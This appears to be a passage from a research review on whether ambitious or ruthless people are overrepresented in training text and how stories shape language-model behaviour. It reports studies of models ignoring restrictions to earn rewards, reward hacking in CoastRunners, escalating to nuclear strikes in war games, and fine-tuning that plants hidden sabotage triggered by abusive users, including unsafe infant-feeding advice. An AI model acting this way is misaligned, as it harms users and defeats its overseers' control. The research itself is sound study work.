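| Other web pages and forums | 31.6% | 0.05% | 41.2% | 1% |
| Everything else | 60.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |

Multiplying each share by the part about extreme people and adding up gives 0.13% of all text in the low case. In the high case the sum is

$$0.103 \times 0.30 + 0.310 \times 0.10 + 0.412 \times 0.01 \approx 0.066$$

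or 6.6%, about fifty times as much.

The corpus shares come from the audits, but the fraction of each category that is about extreme people is a guess. The 10% for factual writing comes from the proportion of conquerors and dictators among Wikipedia's 70 most notable men. The 30% for books has even less evidence to support it. The *K2-Horizon* mix with the high guesses gives 1.3%, while the book-rich mix with the low guesses gives 0.8%, so the guesses matter somewhat more than the choice of mix.

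Neither the low nor the high figure is a strict limit. If 1% of the synthetic "behavior" texts were about extreme people, the low figure would more than double. A definition broad enough to include every dedicated athlete could push the total above 6.6%, because so much of the news and Wikipedia is about sport.

Most training text is not about people, so these percentages understate the imbalance among the people who do appear. If half of the text in the first three rows is about people, and one person in a thousand is extreme, the earlier selection formula gives a selection weight of about 7 in the low case and about 190 in the high case. Extreme people are overrepresented in both cases, but a weight of 7 would be a mild distortion compared with the 300 in the earlier example.

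### Why the share alone settles little

No published audit seems to have labelled the people in a training corpus by ambition. *K2-Horizon* did part of the work by running the topic and format classifiers from *Organize the Web* over 7.75 billion web documents. Researchers could add a rating for how large a person's aim is and another for what the person sacrifices to it.

Raters would need longer passages than the Dolma study used. Three sentences in which Napoleon dictates a letter about bridges look much like three sentences about any engineer, and raters would need the rest of the book to see what the bridges are for. They would also have to separate ambition from success, because a text about a famous surgeon may not mention what the surgeon gave up for their career.

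Even a perfect count would not predict how a model behaves, and Johnson, Ash and colleagues say they establish no causal link between narrative in the training data and what models do. But even the low case, 0.13% of 22 trillion tokens, is about 29 billion tokens, or roughly 220,000 novels. That is ample text for a model to learn in detail how ruthless people think and talk.

A small share of the training text can also change what a model does, as later experiments with stories confirm. The *K2-Horizon* team found this out by accident. About 70 billion tokens of its training text, less than half a percent of the total, recorded AI agents working on software, and in every session the files were in a folder called "workspace". The trained model kept looking for that folder when the files were somewhere else. On tasks that did not say where the files were, it needed twice as many commands, and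 its success rate fell by 40%. The sessions had an unusually strong effect because they came late in training, were consistent with one another, and closely resembled the job the model later had to do. Stories about conquerors are much less consistent, and few of them resemble an assistant's work.

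## Tests of what models expect people to do

Researchers can study how a model expects people to behave without seeing its training data. They ask the model to predict what people will do and compare its answers with what people did. This tests the claim that models overestimate how much ordinary people scheme. In other experiments, researchers ask what the model itself would choose, which is evidence about its own conduct. The two kinds of prompt can differ only in the use of "the person" or "you", so their results are easy to confuse.

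### Predicting how people gamble

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of about 13,000 choices between two gambling machines. At least 15 people had faced each choice. The team kept the 9,831 choices that showed the probabilities and gave the players feedback.

The usual standard of rational choice in such problems is expected value, the average payoff over many plays. If a machine pays $x_i$ dollars with probability $p_i$, its expected value is

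$$EV = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

A machine that pays $100 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of $50. A player who considers only expected value will prefer it to a guaranteed $45, but many people would take the $45.

Liu and colleagues asked five models to predict which machine a person would choose. The models answered immediately in one condition and reasoned step by step first in the other. The table shows how closely the predictions of four of the models matched people's real choices, and how closely they matched the option with the higher expected value (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match).

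| Model | Match with people, answering at once | Match with people, reasoning first | Match with expected value, answering at once | Match with expected value, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices matched expected value at only 0.48. After reasoning, three of these four models therefore predicted that people would follow expected value far more closely than people do, as did Claude 3 Opus, the fifth model (0.76). Reasoning still brought every model's predictions somewhat closer to people's actual choices. When the models answered without reasoning, they made different mistakes. GPT-4-Turbo seems to have predicted roughly rational choices most of the time and ignored the probabilities in a minority of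 cases.

Two features of the test may exaggerate the result. The prompts state that the person chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", and a model that takes this literally has little reason to predict that the person will do anything else. A model that has to name one person's choice should also name the more popular machine every time, even if it estimates that 40% of people prefer the other. Liu and colleagues partly dealt with this second problem by asking for percentages too, and GPT-4o's percentages still matched expected value at 0.85.

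The team also replaced the person in the prompt with a monkey. GPT-4o then predicted less rational choices, which were closer to real people's choices (0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 when the prompt described men or women of various ages).

### Why this is a skew towards maximizing only

These models predict that people will pick the best option more consistently than they do. This is a skew towards maximizing rather than ambition, since someone with modest aims may also pick the machine with the higher expected value. The gambles also can't show the conduct that defines an extreme goal-driven agent, because money is the only aim and nobody else loses when the player wins. They don't test satisficing well either, because the player can already see both machines and has no other options to search for.

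Stories about unusual people are only one possible cause of the skew, and not an obvious one, since conquerors in stories often take terrible risks. A simpler explanation is that people make the same assumption about one another. In an experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), people looked at 47 choices between bags of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Their rankings agreed almost perfectly (0.98) with a theory in which the chooser is rational apart from some random error. A standard version of this theory gives the probability of choosing option $j$ as

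$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

where $U_j$ is the total value of the items in option $j$ to the chooser. If one bag is worth 2 and the other 1, the chooser takes the better bag about 73% of the time. An observer who believes this can use Bayes' rule to work backwards from a choice to the values behind it.

Liu and colleagues gave the same task to language models. After reasoning, GPT-4o produced rankings that correlated with people's at 0.97, or 0.87 when the task used electric shocks instead of sweets. So the model makes the same mistake that people make about each other, and it could have learned this from almost anything people write about other people's motives, including divorce petitions and gossip columns. Liu and colleagues suggest that another cause is editors removing errors of reasoning from books and articles before publication. Textbooks probably contribute too, because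 exercises that set out probabilities and payoffs usually end with a calculation.

Models can also overestimate people's kindness. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) tested GPT-4 on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to share money and the other has no say. In one version, only 5% of real players acted altruistically, but GPT-4 predicted 36.8%. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the result suggests that a model can overestimate how rational people are without overestimating how selfish they are.

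### Guessing what other people will guess

Scheming requires thinking about what other people are thinking. So does the game Guess the Number, unlike choosing between gambling machines. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess about 25. A player who expects the others to pick 25 should pick about 12, and if everyone keeps reasoning this way, they all pick 0.

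In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had five models play 16 versions of the game that earlier researchers had tried on people. In the version above, the original student players picked 27.05 on average, and all five models picked lower numbers. HSE University's December 2025 summary, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, explains that models often lose because they expect too much logic from their opponents.

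The results support this for only some of the models. If the students average 27.05, the winning number is about 13.5, so a model that predicts them well should guess lower than they do. Doubling a model's guess gives the average that would make the guess correct.

| Player | Average guess | Opponents' average that would make it correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.17 | 18.3 |
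| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.58 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.42 | 40.8 |

If the models were trying to win, Llama and Gemini overestimated the students, Claude was nearly right, and the two GPT models underestimated them. The university's explanation fits the results better when the target is two thirds of the average. In that version the students averaged 36.73, and every model's guess would have been correct only if the average had been lower. The GPT models were close, with guesses that would have been correct for an average of about 33.

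The prompt also told the models that they had the same skills, knowledge and education as their opponents. A model that followed this closely would have tried to play like a student, but all five played in a more sophisticated way than real students. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini guessed slightly higher than the real participants when the opponents were audiences at game theory conferences.

### Whether newer models still do this

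No published study seems to have repeated the gamble predictions with models from 2026, so it is an open question whether the newest models still predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. Much more evidence exists about the models' own choices, which in gambles have moved further towards maximizing.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tasks. In one task, players saw ten red and blue boxes, guessed the colour of the box that hid a coin, and bet part of their points on the guess. When six boxes are one colour, a player who bets $b$ points on that colour gains $0.6b - 0.4b = 0.2b$ on average, so the largest possible bet has the highest expected value. People bet about a quarter of their points at these odds and bet more as the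 odds improved. Two models trained to reason at length, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% whatever the odds. Gemini 1.5 Pro bet more cautiously than people, usually less than 30%.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested several generations of OpenAI's models. They offered each model a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, and varied the guaranteed payment to find the amount at which the model was indifferent. For GPT-4.1 this was 7.57 tokens, so the model gave up some expected value for safety. The amount rose to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. On this measure, 9.49 corresponds to choosing purely by expected value.

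More worryingly, many of the best models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, based their choices in every scenario on the numbers, and surprisingly little on what was at stake or on legal and moral constraints. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and its choices depended more on context, while Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Making models larger therefore does not automatically produce the trend. Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with even odds, and they warn that the choices may not predict what a model does as an agent.

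Models look less like maximizers when choosing between products. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, September 2026) tested 12 models on choices between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a chef's knife. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat, and others as a routine replacement. Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was a treat, as people do, although the product and its price were the same.

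An economic theory of human choice explains this as a shift in attention from price to quality when people buy a treat. The models showed both more concern for quality and less for price in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt that the team analysed, and just one of these changes in most of the rest. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made the choices more consistent or more human.

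The shopping results are consistent with the gambling results if models maximize mainly when a prompt supplies the numbers for a calculation. A chef's knife has a price, but there is no formula for how much a better blade is worth.

### Literary characters and villains

Novels and plays offer a more direct test of how models imagine ambitious people. In *Literary characters and GPT-4*, Abrams (2025) had GPT-4 play the dictator game as 148 well-known characters, from Shakespeare's to Elena Ferrante's. GPT-4 made selfish decisions 50% of the time when playing seventeenth-century characters and 19% of the time when playing twenty-first-century ones. Male characters were more selfish than female ones, especially in the earlier centuries. When GPT-4 listed the characters' traits, "manipulative", "ambitious" and "ruthless" were prominent for the older characters, and "empathetic", "fair" and "selfless"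 for the most recent.

This is evidence about GPT-4's idea of the characters, which may come from critics and study guides as much as from the original texts. The decline may also reflect a change of genre, since many famous characters from Shakespeare's time are kings or usurpers, and recent novels have few of either. But GPT-4 clearly did not treat everyone in literature as a schemer. Its expectations varied by character, as they should if a model corrects for context. A prompt that sounds like a Jacobean tragedy may still produce a more selfish character than one that sounds like a modern novel.

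*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models act out scenes from fiction. The researchers chose 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave each model a character profile and a scene to continue. Other language models then deducted points for every action or line that was out of character. The average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists.

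The models often made cunning characters openly aggressive. In one scene from a fantasy novel, a manipulative queen tries to charm her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her insult him until he threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, the best of the 18 systems at playing villains, wrote a quiet exchange of hints and provocations.

Yi and colleagues blame models' poor portrayal of villains on safety training, which discourages deceit and selfishness. This is plausible, but they did not test any base models, and villains may be harder to write. AI judges may also be biased about how a villain should behave. Even so, an assistant can evidently portray schemers poorly despite a surplus of them in its training text. A model that plays villains poorly may still be good at deceiving a real customer.

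Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled about half of the egoists and villains ambitious (203 of 400), but only a sixth of the good characters (66 of 400). It labeled 254 of the good characters resilient, compared with 27 of the egoists and villains. As in the survey of British novels, the desire to get ahead was more typical of villains, and persistence of heroes. This again suggests that an assistant could learn to persist without becoming power-hungry.

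### Stories that models write

When a user asks for a story without describing the characters, the model has to supply them. If the ambitious people in its training text dominated its representation of people in general, ambitious characters should appear in these stories.

Post-trained models mostly write about people who are not extremely ambitious. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In the usual plot, the hero lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, likewise found that model-written stories were uniformly positive and had less tension than human ones.

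So the default character has modest ambitions, even though novelists depend on conflict. Either the models never picked up the overrepresentation of ambitious people in their training text, or later training masks its effect. The villain experiment favours the second explanation, because the models could describe ruthless characters even when they played them badly. However, these studies used older models, and newer ones may write less bland fiction. Bland stories are also weak evidence about conduct, since a model may write gentle fiction because users and developers prefer it.

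### Models as national leaders

War games suggest the opposite. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models ran eight imaginary countries for two weeks of simulated time. Each day they chose from a list of actions that ranged from sending messages to launching nuclear weapons. All five models escalated to some extent, sometimes from a peaceful start, and tended to begin arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4's base model was the most violent and the least predictable.

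The team suggested that the cause lies in the training text. Scholars of international relations write much more about how countries escalate conflicts than about how they calm them down, so a model trained on this work may predict escalation as the normal next step. This would be conditional skew, since a model may correctly predict that most countries are at peace on most days and still predict escalation when a prompt resembles the start of a crisis.

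Rivera and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it. One objection is that many scholars study escalation to prevent it, and scholars have also written extensively about deterrence and arms control. The base model's behaviour is also hard to interpret, because it had not been trained to follow instructions. In one simulation it gave the opening text of *Star Wars* as its reasoning. This suggests that fiction can influence a serious decision, but it also suggests that the model was no longer following the task.

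Recent models still escalate, even though they don't get lost in this way. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. The models bluffed and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. None chose to give in, even when losing badly.

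The rules may explain some of this. Payne's list of options drew on the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, so it could prompt the models to think in terms of Kahn's writing. Deadlines also mattered, since GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when time was running out. The deadline changed what the model had to do to win, while its training text stayed the same, so the skew in that text cannot by itself explain the difference.

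Anyone might be reckless in a game without real deaths, so it helps to compare models with human players. Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts playing them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared people and models more closely by giving 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts on strategy but differed on particular actions, and how violent they were depended on the model and the instructions.

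When Lamparth and colleagues had the models act out the discussion among a team of advisers, the advisers agreed with one another to an absurd degree. Describing the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. Advisers drawn from political thrillers should have been rivals, but these were more like the harmonious villagers in the model-written stories, even when they agreed on an aggressive policy.

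### Comparing base models with assistants

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions helps separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using records of psychology experiments on 208,021 people. They measured the probability each model gave to people's actual responses.

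Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small on average, at 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason, but they are growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for models that follow instructions rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept improving. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture the shortcuts and biases in human decisions, and that training to give correct answers overwrites them.

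If this is right, later training is at least partly why models overestimate how rational people are, and the text itself gives a more accurate picture. However, fine-tuning the model Centaur on records of human choices made it better at predicting what people do, even in experiments unlike those in its training data.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that the effect of post-training on how well models predict people depends on the situation. It compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, negotiation and other games with several rounds. The base models predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. People bear grudges and return favours in such games, but post-trained models may learn to expect the behaviour that people approve of. In *SimBench* (2025),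 instruction-tuned models were also less accurate than base models on questions that divided people.

In single-round games, however, the post-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as the base models, and in choices between lotteries about twice as often. Post-training may improve a model's first guess about a lottery, while step-by-step calculation pushes the final answer too far towards expected value. This would reconcile the lottery result with the idea that later training made models too rational about gambles. The models in the earlier gamble test were most overrational after reasoning, whereas Shapira and colleagues read off the probability that a model gave to each answer without letting it reason first.

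In the war games, by contrast, GPT-4's base model was more violent than the finished assistant. On the present evidence, later training seems to make models calculate more and behave more agreeably, while more of the aggression seems to come from the raw text. The evidence about the raw text is limited, because it comes from very few base models and one of them was quoting *Star Wars*.

### How rewards produce single-minded conduct

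Later training can also produce ruthless conduct independently of stories. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, the model gets no reward for following a restriction that gets in the way.

Suppose that an agent ignores a restriction, such as a locked folder, in 5% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and attempts that respect the restriction succeed 40% of the time. Developers keep the successful attempts and train the agent to reproduce them in the same proportions. If $q_n$ is the share of attempts that ignore the restriction after $n$ rounds, then

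$$\frac{q_n}{1-q_n} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^n$$

The share rises from 5% to about 7% after one round and to 75% after ten. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only a shortcut that works and a reward that doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so it can operate even if the agent has no wish for power and no villain to imitate.

Systems that were never trained on text behave like this too. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

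Rewards can also remove an agent's habit of stopping when a result is good enough, if its reward rises with every improvement and extra effort carries no penalty. Developers can change this by penalising time spent or broken restrictions, or by rewarding an agent that asks for permission. Claude Opus 5's caution in the risk tests, whatever its cause, shows that a capable model does not have to choose purely by expected value.

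Stories could still affect the starting share of attempts that ignore the restriction, because a model trained on text about many ruthless people might try such shortcuts more often. In this example, though, the reward matters much more. If stories doubled the starting share from 5% to 10%, the agent would reach roughly the same level after eight rounds of training instead of ten. If ignoring the restriction did not raise the success rate, the share would stay at 10% however many rounds the training lasted.

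## Experiments that train models on stories and life histories

Researchers can isolate the effect of stories on a language model by training copies of it on different text. Comparing finished models cannot do this, because they also differ in size, data and later training. The clearest results come from short stories written for these experiments. An assistant trained on them can pick up the habits of human characters, and it picks up more from some characters than from others.

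### What novels add to a model's predictions

Roland and So ran one of the few experiments with real novels. They trained two copies of BERT, Google's 2018 model, on 2 billion words each. One copy's text came entirely from Wikipedia, while a quarter of the other's came from novels, including many romance and fantasy novels. BERT learns by predicting a hidden word from the words on either side, so the researchers could compare the copies word by word.

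On Wikipedia articles that neither copy had seen, the copy trained only on Wikipedia did slightly better, with 65% of its guesses correct against 63% for the copy that had seen novels. But the copy that had seen novels was consistently better at a couple of dozen words, including pronouns such as "you" and "she", the verbs "want" and "know", and words for possibilities, such as "could" and "would". Writers need these words to describe people's wishes and plans. The list also includes "scorer" and the euro sign, so not all of it reflects what the model learned from fiction.

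On unseen novels, the copy trained on fiction predicted 66% of the words correctly and the other copy 54%. Roland and So examined the passages where training on fiction had helped most, one from each of fifty authors. Every passage had at least two characters, and nearly all came from a turning point in the plot. They define these high-stakes moments broadly, to include fights, sex, the first meeting of future lovers and the discovery of a clue. In the passage they discuss most closely, the owner of a bed and breakfast clenches his jaw but agrees to leave an injured actress to rest in hospital, and promises to come back with dinner.

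Novels, then, largely add to an encyclopedia by showing how people read one another's intentions under pressure, a skill that nurses need as well as schemers. Popular fiction is full of turning points, so the experiment needed a comparison with fifty randomly chosen passages to show whether the model really learned most from them. BERT is also old, tiny by current standards and not an assistant, so the experiment concerns only prediction.

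### Training an assistant on stories about human helpers

*Story Imprinting* (2026), a study by the research group Truthful AI, tested how fine-tuning on short stories about people affects an assistant's behavior in ordinary conversations. The team used models that had already been trained as assistants, mainly GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi-K2.6.

To write each story, a language model first produced a dialogue in which one person helps another with an everyday matter, such as planning a trip, and then added narration around it. For training, the team presented each story as the Assistant's reply to a user who had asked for one, so the Assistant was the story's author rather than a character in it.

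In some of the stories, the helper gives good advice until the other character insults them, then stays friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on three sets of 6,000 stories, which contained 0, 100 or 2,000 of these sabotage stories. Another model then played a user who wanted advice on subjects the stories had not covered, such as insulin doses or a circuit breaker that kept tripping. In half of the conversations, this user became abusive partway through.

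Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 0.3% of conversations with an abusive user. The rate was 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone and 16% after training on the set with 100 sabotage stories. The model trained on that set never gave harmful advice to polite users. The sabotage stories made up less than 2% of the set, but they were enough to give the Assistant a habit that conflicts with its post-training, and the habit appeared only in the situation where the characters had shown it.

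Models trained on more sabotage stories gave harmful advice more often, but the increase was far less than proportional. With twenty times as many stories, severe cases rose about threefold, from 9.1% to 27.5% of conversations with abusive users. In Kimi-K2.6, harmful advice of any severity also rose about threefold, from 18.6% to 59.9%. If the rate follows a power law between these two points, halving the number of stories would lower it by less than a quarter. Removing half of the text about conquerors from a corpus might likewise reduce its effect on a model by much less than half.

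The 16% figure may overstate sabotage, because a model that has given safe advice may take an insult as a rejection of that advice and withdraw it to please the user. The team therefore ran a stricter test, in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one case, a user mentions an eight-month-old son, later calls the Assistant's writing dull and robotic, and then asks whether to stir banana or honey into the boy's oatmeal. Honey can give infants botulism. GPT-4.1 trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the unsafe option, but the version trained on 2,000 did so in 8.4% to 64.4% of its replies, depending on the question. Kimi-K2.6 did so in 3.2% to 21.5% of its replies after training on only 100 stories.

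These results weaken the argument that a model learns from authors, who are mostly doing something ordinary, rather than from their characters. The Assistant wrote these stories itself, as users often ask it to, and still took on a character's habit. The persona account of Marks and colleagues doesn't obviously predict this either, because someone who writes a story on request is just being helpful. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the model learns which behaviour follows a kind of situation and repeats it whenever its internal state is similar enough, even if the new setting is a chat and the speaker is an AI.

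### Preferences that characters never state

In another set of stories, the helpers give good advice throughout, and only the narration hints at what they enjoy. One helper's fingers settle on a spreadsheet like a pianist's finding the keys. Another helper's fingers stop in mid-air when a colleague asks about the same kind of task. The team removed any story whose narration stated the preference openly.

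After fine-tuning on 4,000 of these stories, Kimi-K2.6 had to choose between working on a spreadsheet and comforting someone in distress. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time if the helpers in the stories seemed to like spreadsheets, 16% if they seemed to dislike them, and 43% if the narration was neutral. The preference also spread to tasks the stories never mentioned. The model trained on helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets preferred logic puzzles to recommending comforting books or films 61% of the time, compared with 32% for the model trained on helpers who seemed to dislike them.

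*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found a similar effect with first-person text. Ten open models of various sizes learned only the immediate reactions that follow from one core belief. All ten then chose the belief itself 14 to 24 percentage points more often.

Novelists often convey ambition indirectly too. They might show a character reading work messages at a funeral, but few of their characters announce that they would give up their family for a promotion. A filter that removed open statements of ruthless aims from a corpus would miss such scenes, and the spreadsheet experiment suggests that a model could still learn from them.

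### The affinity effect

The helpers in these stories were polite and knowledgeable, much like the Assistant. To test whether the resemblance mattered, *Story Imprinting* compared different kinds of character. In half of one set of 8,000 stories, a helpful character starts talking about bees when told not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive and unhelpful character talks about crows in the same situation. The quirks are deliberately silly, so that an assistant that brings up bees when a user writes "don't" almost certainly learned to do so from the stories. The paper also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn than the other.

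The stories contained the two quirks equally often, but the Assistant adopted the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers call this the affinity effect. They also found it in other pairs of characters, including one pair that differed only in the university each was associated with.

| Characters compared | First character's quirk | Second character's quirk |
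|---|---|---|
| Helpful adviser, dismissive adviser | About 50% | About 10% |
| Helpful adviser, polite person seeking help | About 30% | About 20% |
| Adviser linked to an elite university, adviser linked to a non-elite one | 49.6% | 21.7% |

The university result is the strangest, because the stories indicated a character's university only through objects such as a sweatshirt or a branded cup, and developers don't train the Assistant to think of itself as a Yale graduate. Yet the Assistant adopted the characters' opinions in the same way as their quirks. GPT-4.1 put future generations first in 54.8% of its answers when the characters from elite universities had argued for doing so, and in 21.1% when they had argued for helping people alive today. The team suggests that the Assistant may resemble such characters simply because it is an expert on many technical subjects. In preliminary experiments,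 the team also found hints that social status matters more generally.

The model had also learned the dismissive character's quirk. When the team used a system prompt (instructions given to a model before a conversation) to make the model dismissive, it showed that quirk more often than the helpful character's. In another test, one of the rival characters was sarcastic, wrote in lists and ended each reply in French. As the team added these features to the prompts one by one, the Assistant mostly showed more of that character's quirk and less of the other's.

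The effect also appeared in a base model, so it does not depend on the training that turns a model into an assistant. The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the stories, then used sample dialogues to set up either a helpful or a dismissive speaker. Each speaker tended to show the quirk of the character it resembled.

### What this suggests about conquerors and schemers

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with ambition as the trait that varies, so applying the existing results to ambitious characters is an inference. If the affinity effect holds for them, a model learns how conquerors behave and can reproduce it, but a helpful Assistant takes on relatively little of that behavior. Napoleon giving orders is not much like an adviser answering questions, and neither are the disagreeable antagonists of the British novels. A surplus of such people would then affect the default Assistant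 less than their share of the text suggests. It would matter more when a user asks for a ruthless negotiator or a system prompt describes one.

A likeable character with an obsessive aim may influence the Assistant more than one who resembles it less. For example, a patient doctor might answer every question and give up sleep, savings and family to find a cure. This doctor resembles the Assistant in everything but the extremity of the aim, so the Assistant might adopt more of that aim. Marie Curie, who taught at the Sorbonne, is closer to this type than to Napoleon. Developers would be pleased if the Assistant picked up only her persistence.

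The sabotage stories suggest a worse possibility, that a character who is usually helpful can pass on a harmful habit that stays hidden until something triggers it. The teacher in *Breaking Bad*, for example, explains things clearly but becomes ruthless when someone threatens his business. By this reasoning, he is more likely than Genghis Khan to give an assistant bad habits.

Many of the politicians, scientists and company founders in biographies are linked to famous universities, and nearly all have high status. If prestige makes a character more influential, some power-seekers could pass on more of their traits to a model than their rudeness would suggest. The experiments did not test prestige against helpfulness, so they don't show which matters more.

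The missing experiment would cost little to run. Researchers could write two sets of stories about equally kind and competent advisers, one in which the adviser stops when a result is good enough and one in which the adviser sacrifices everything else to improve it. They could then fine-tune a separate model on each set, give both models a task with a clear stopping point, and see which one continues past it.

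### Where these traits sit inside a model

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) investigates why narrow training on insecure code or bad advice can make a model malicious in general. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. From 2.1 million features for GPT-4o, they picked the thousand whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. They then added each one to the original model's activity to see which produced malicious answers.

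Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was linked to morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the models trained on bad data behave better. Four of the other nine respond to fiction, including one for conflict in fan fiction, and several respond to sarcasm. Training on bad car maintenance advice can therefore strengthen a feature that the model learned partly from stories.

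However, the characters in text that activates the strongest feature are more nasty than ambitious. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (OpenAI, 2025), a summary of the same research, gives three passages that activate it. In one, two German servicemen laugh about wartime attacks, including one on a crowd in an English market square. In another, a man boasts about his method for seducing women. Only the third shows a schemer, a character in Harry Potter fan fiction who plans to trap Harry into marriage and looks forward to having such a famous husband.

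The method could also have missed a feature in GPT-4o for ambitious but law-abiding people. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They explicitly did not count a mere wish for more power.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described the features that training on bad advice weakens. Many of them respond to explanations and advice. Strengthening the most effective one reduced malicious answers to below 1% in every badly trained model. Another of the top ten responds to advice about planning that takes risks into account, which suggests that careful planning is linked to the Assistant's good behaviour. The villains' traits apparently gain influence partly because the Assistant's traits weaken.

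Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined when such traits form. They used Olmo 3, whose makers also released copies saved at many points during pretraining. At each point, they had the model continue texts about a cruel character called Alex and about a harmless one, and recorded its average internal activity in the two cases, $\bar{h}^{+}$ and $\bar{h}^{-}$. The difference,

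$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

is a direction for cruelty, which the team called "evil". Adding a multiple of $v$ to the model's activity should make its text more cruel. The team did the same for flattery, rudeness and humour.

Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour was still weak at the end. Directions taken early in pretraining could still change the behaviour of the finished assistant, so post-training had weakened these traits without removing them. In a second model, Apertus, however, the early directions for evil had almost no effect on the finished assistant. The form of the text made little difference. A direction taken from narration about Alex also made the model crueller in dialogue, much as traits passed from stories to chats in *Story Imprinting*.

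Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil texts by four motives for cruelty that the psychologist Roy Baumeister had described: using harm as a means to an end, taking pleasure in it (sadism), responding to a wounded ego, and serving an ideal. The last two motives were rare throughout pretraining, while sadism became more common early on. The direction may therefore fit a sadist better than a zealot or an avenger like Captain Ahab. The prompts explain some of this pattern, because they influenced which kinds of evil the model wrote about.

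The map of roles by Lu and colleagues offers some support for the optimistic view that assistants inherit moderation. They also compared the Assistant with 240 traits. In Gemma 2, one of the three models, "moderate" and "calm" were among the five traits closest to the Assistant, and "zealous" was among the five furthest away. In Llama 3.3, the closest traits included "patient" but also "strategic", which could also describe a very ambitious person.

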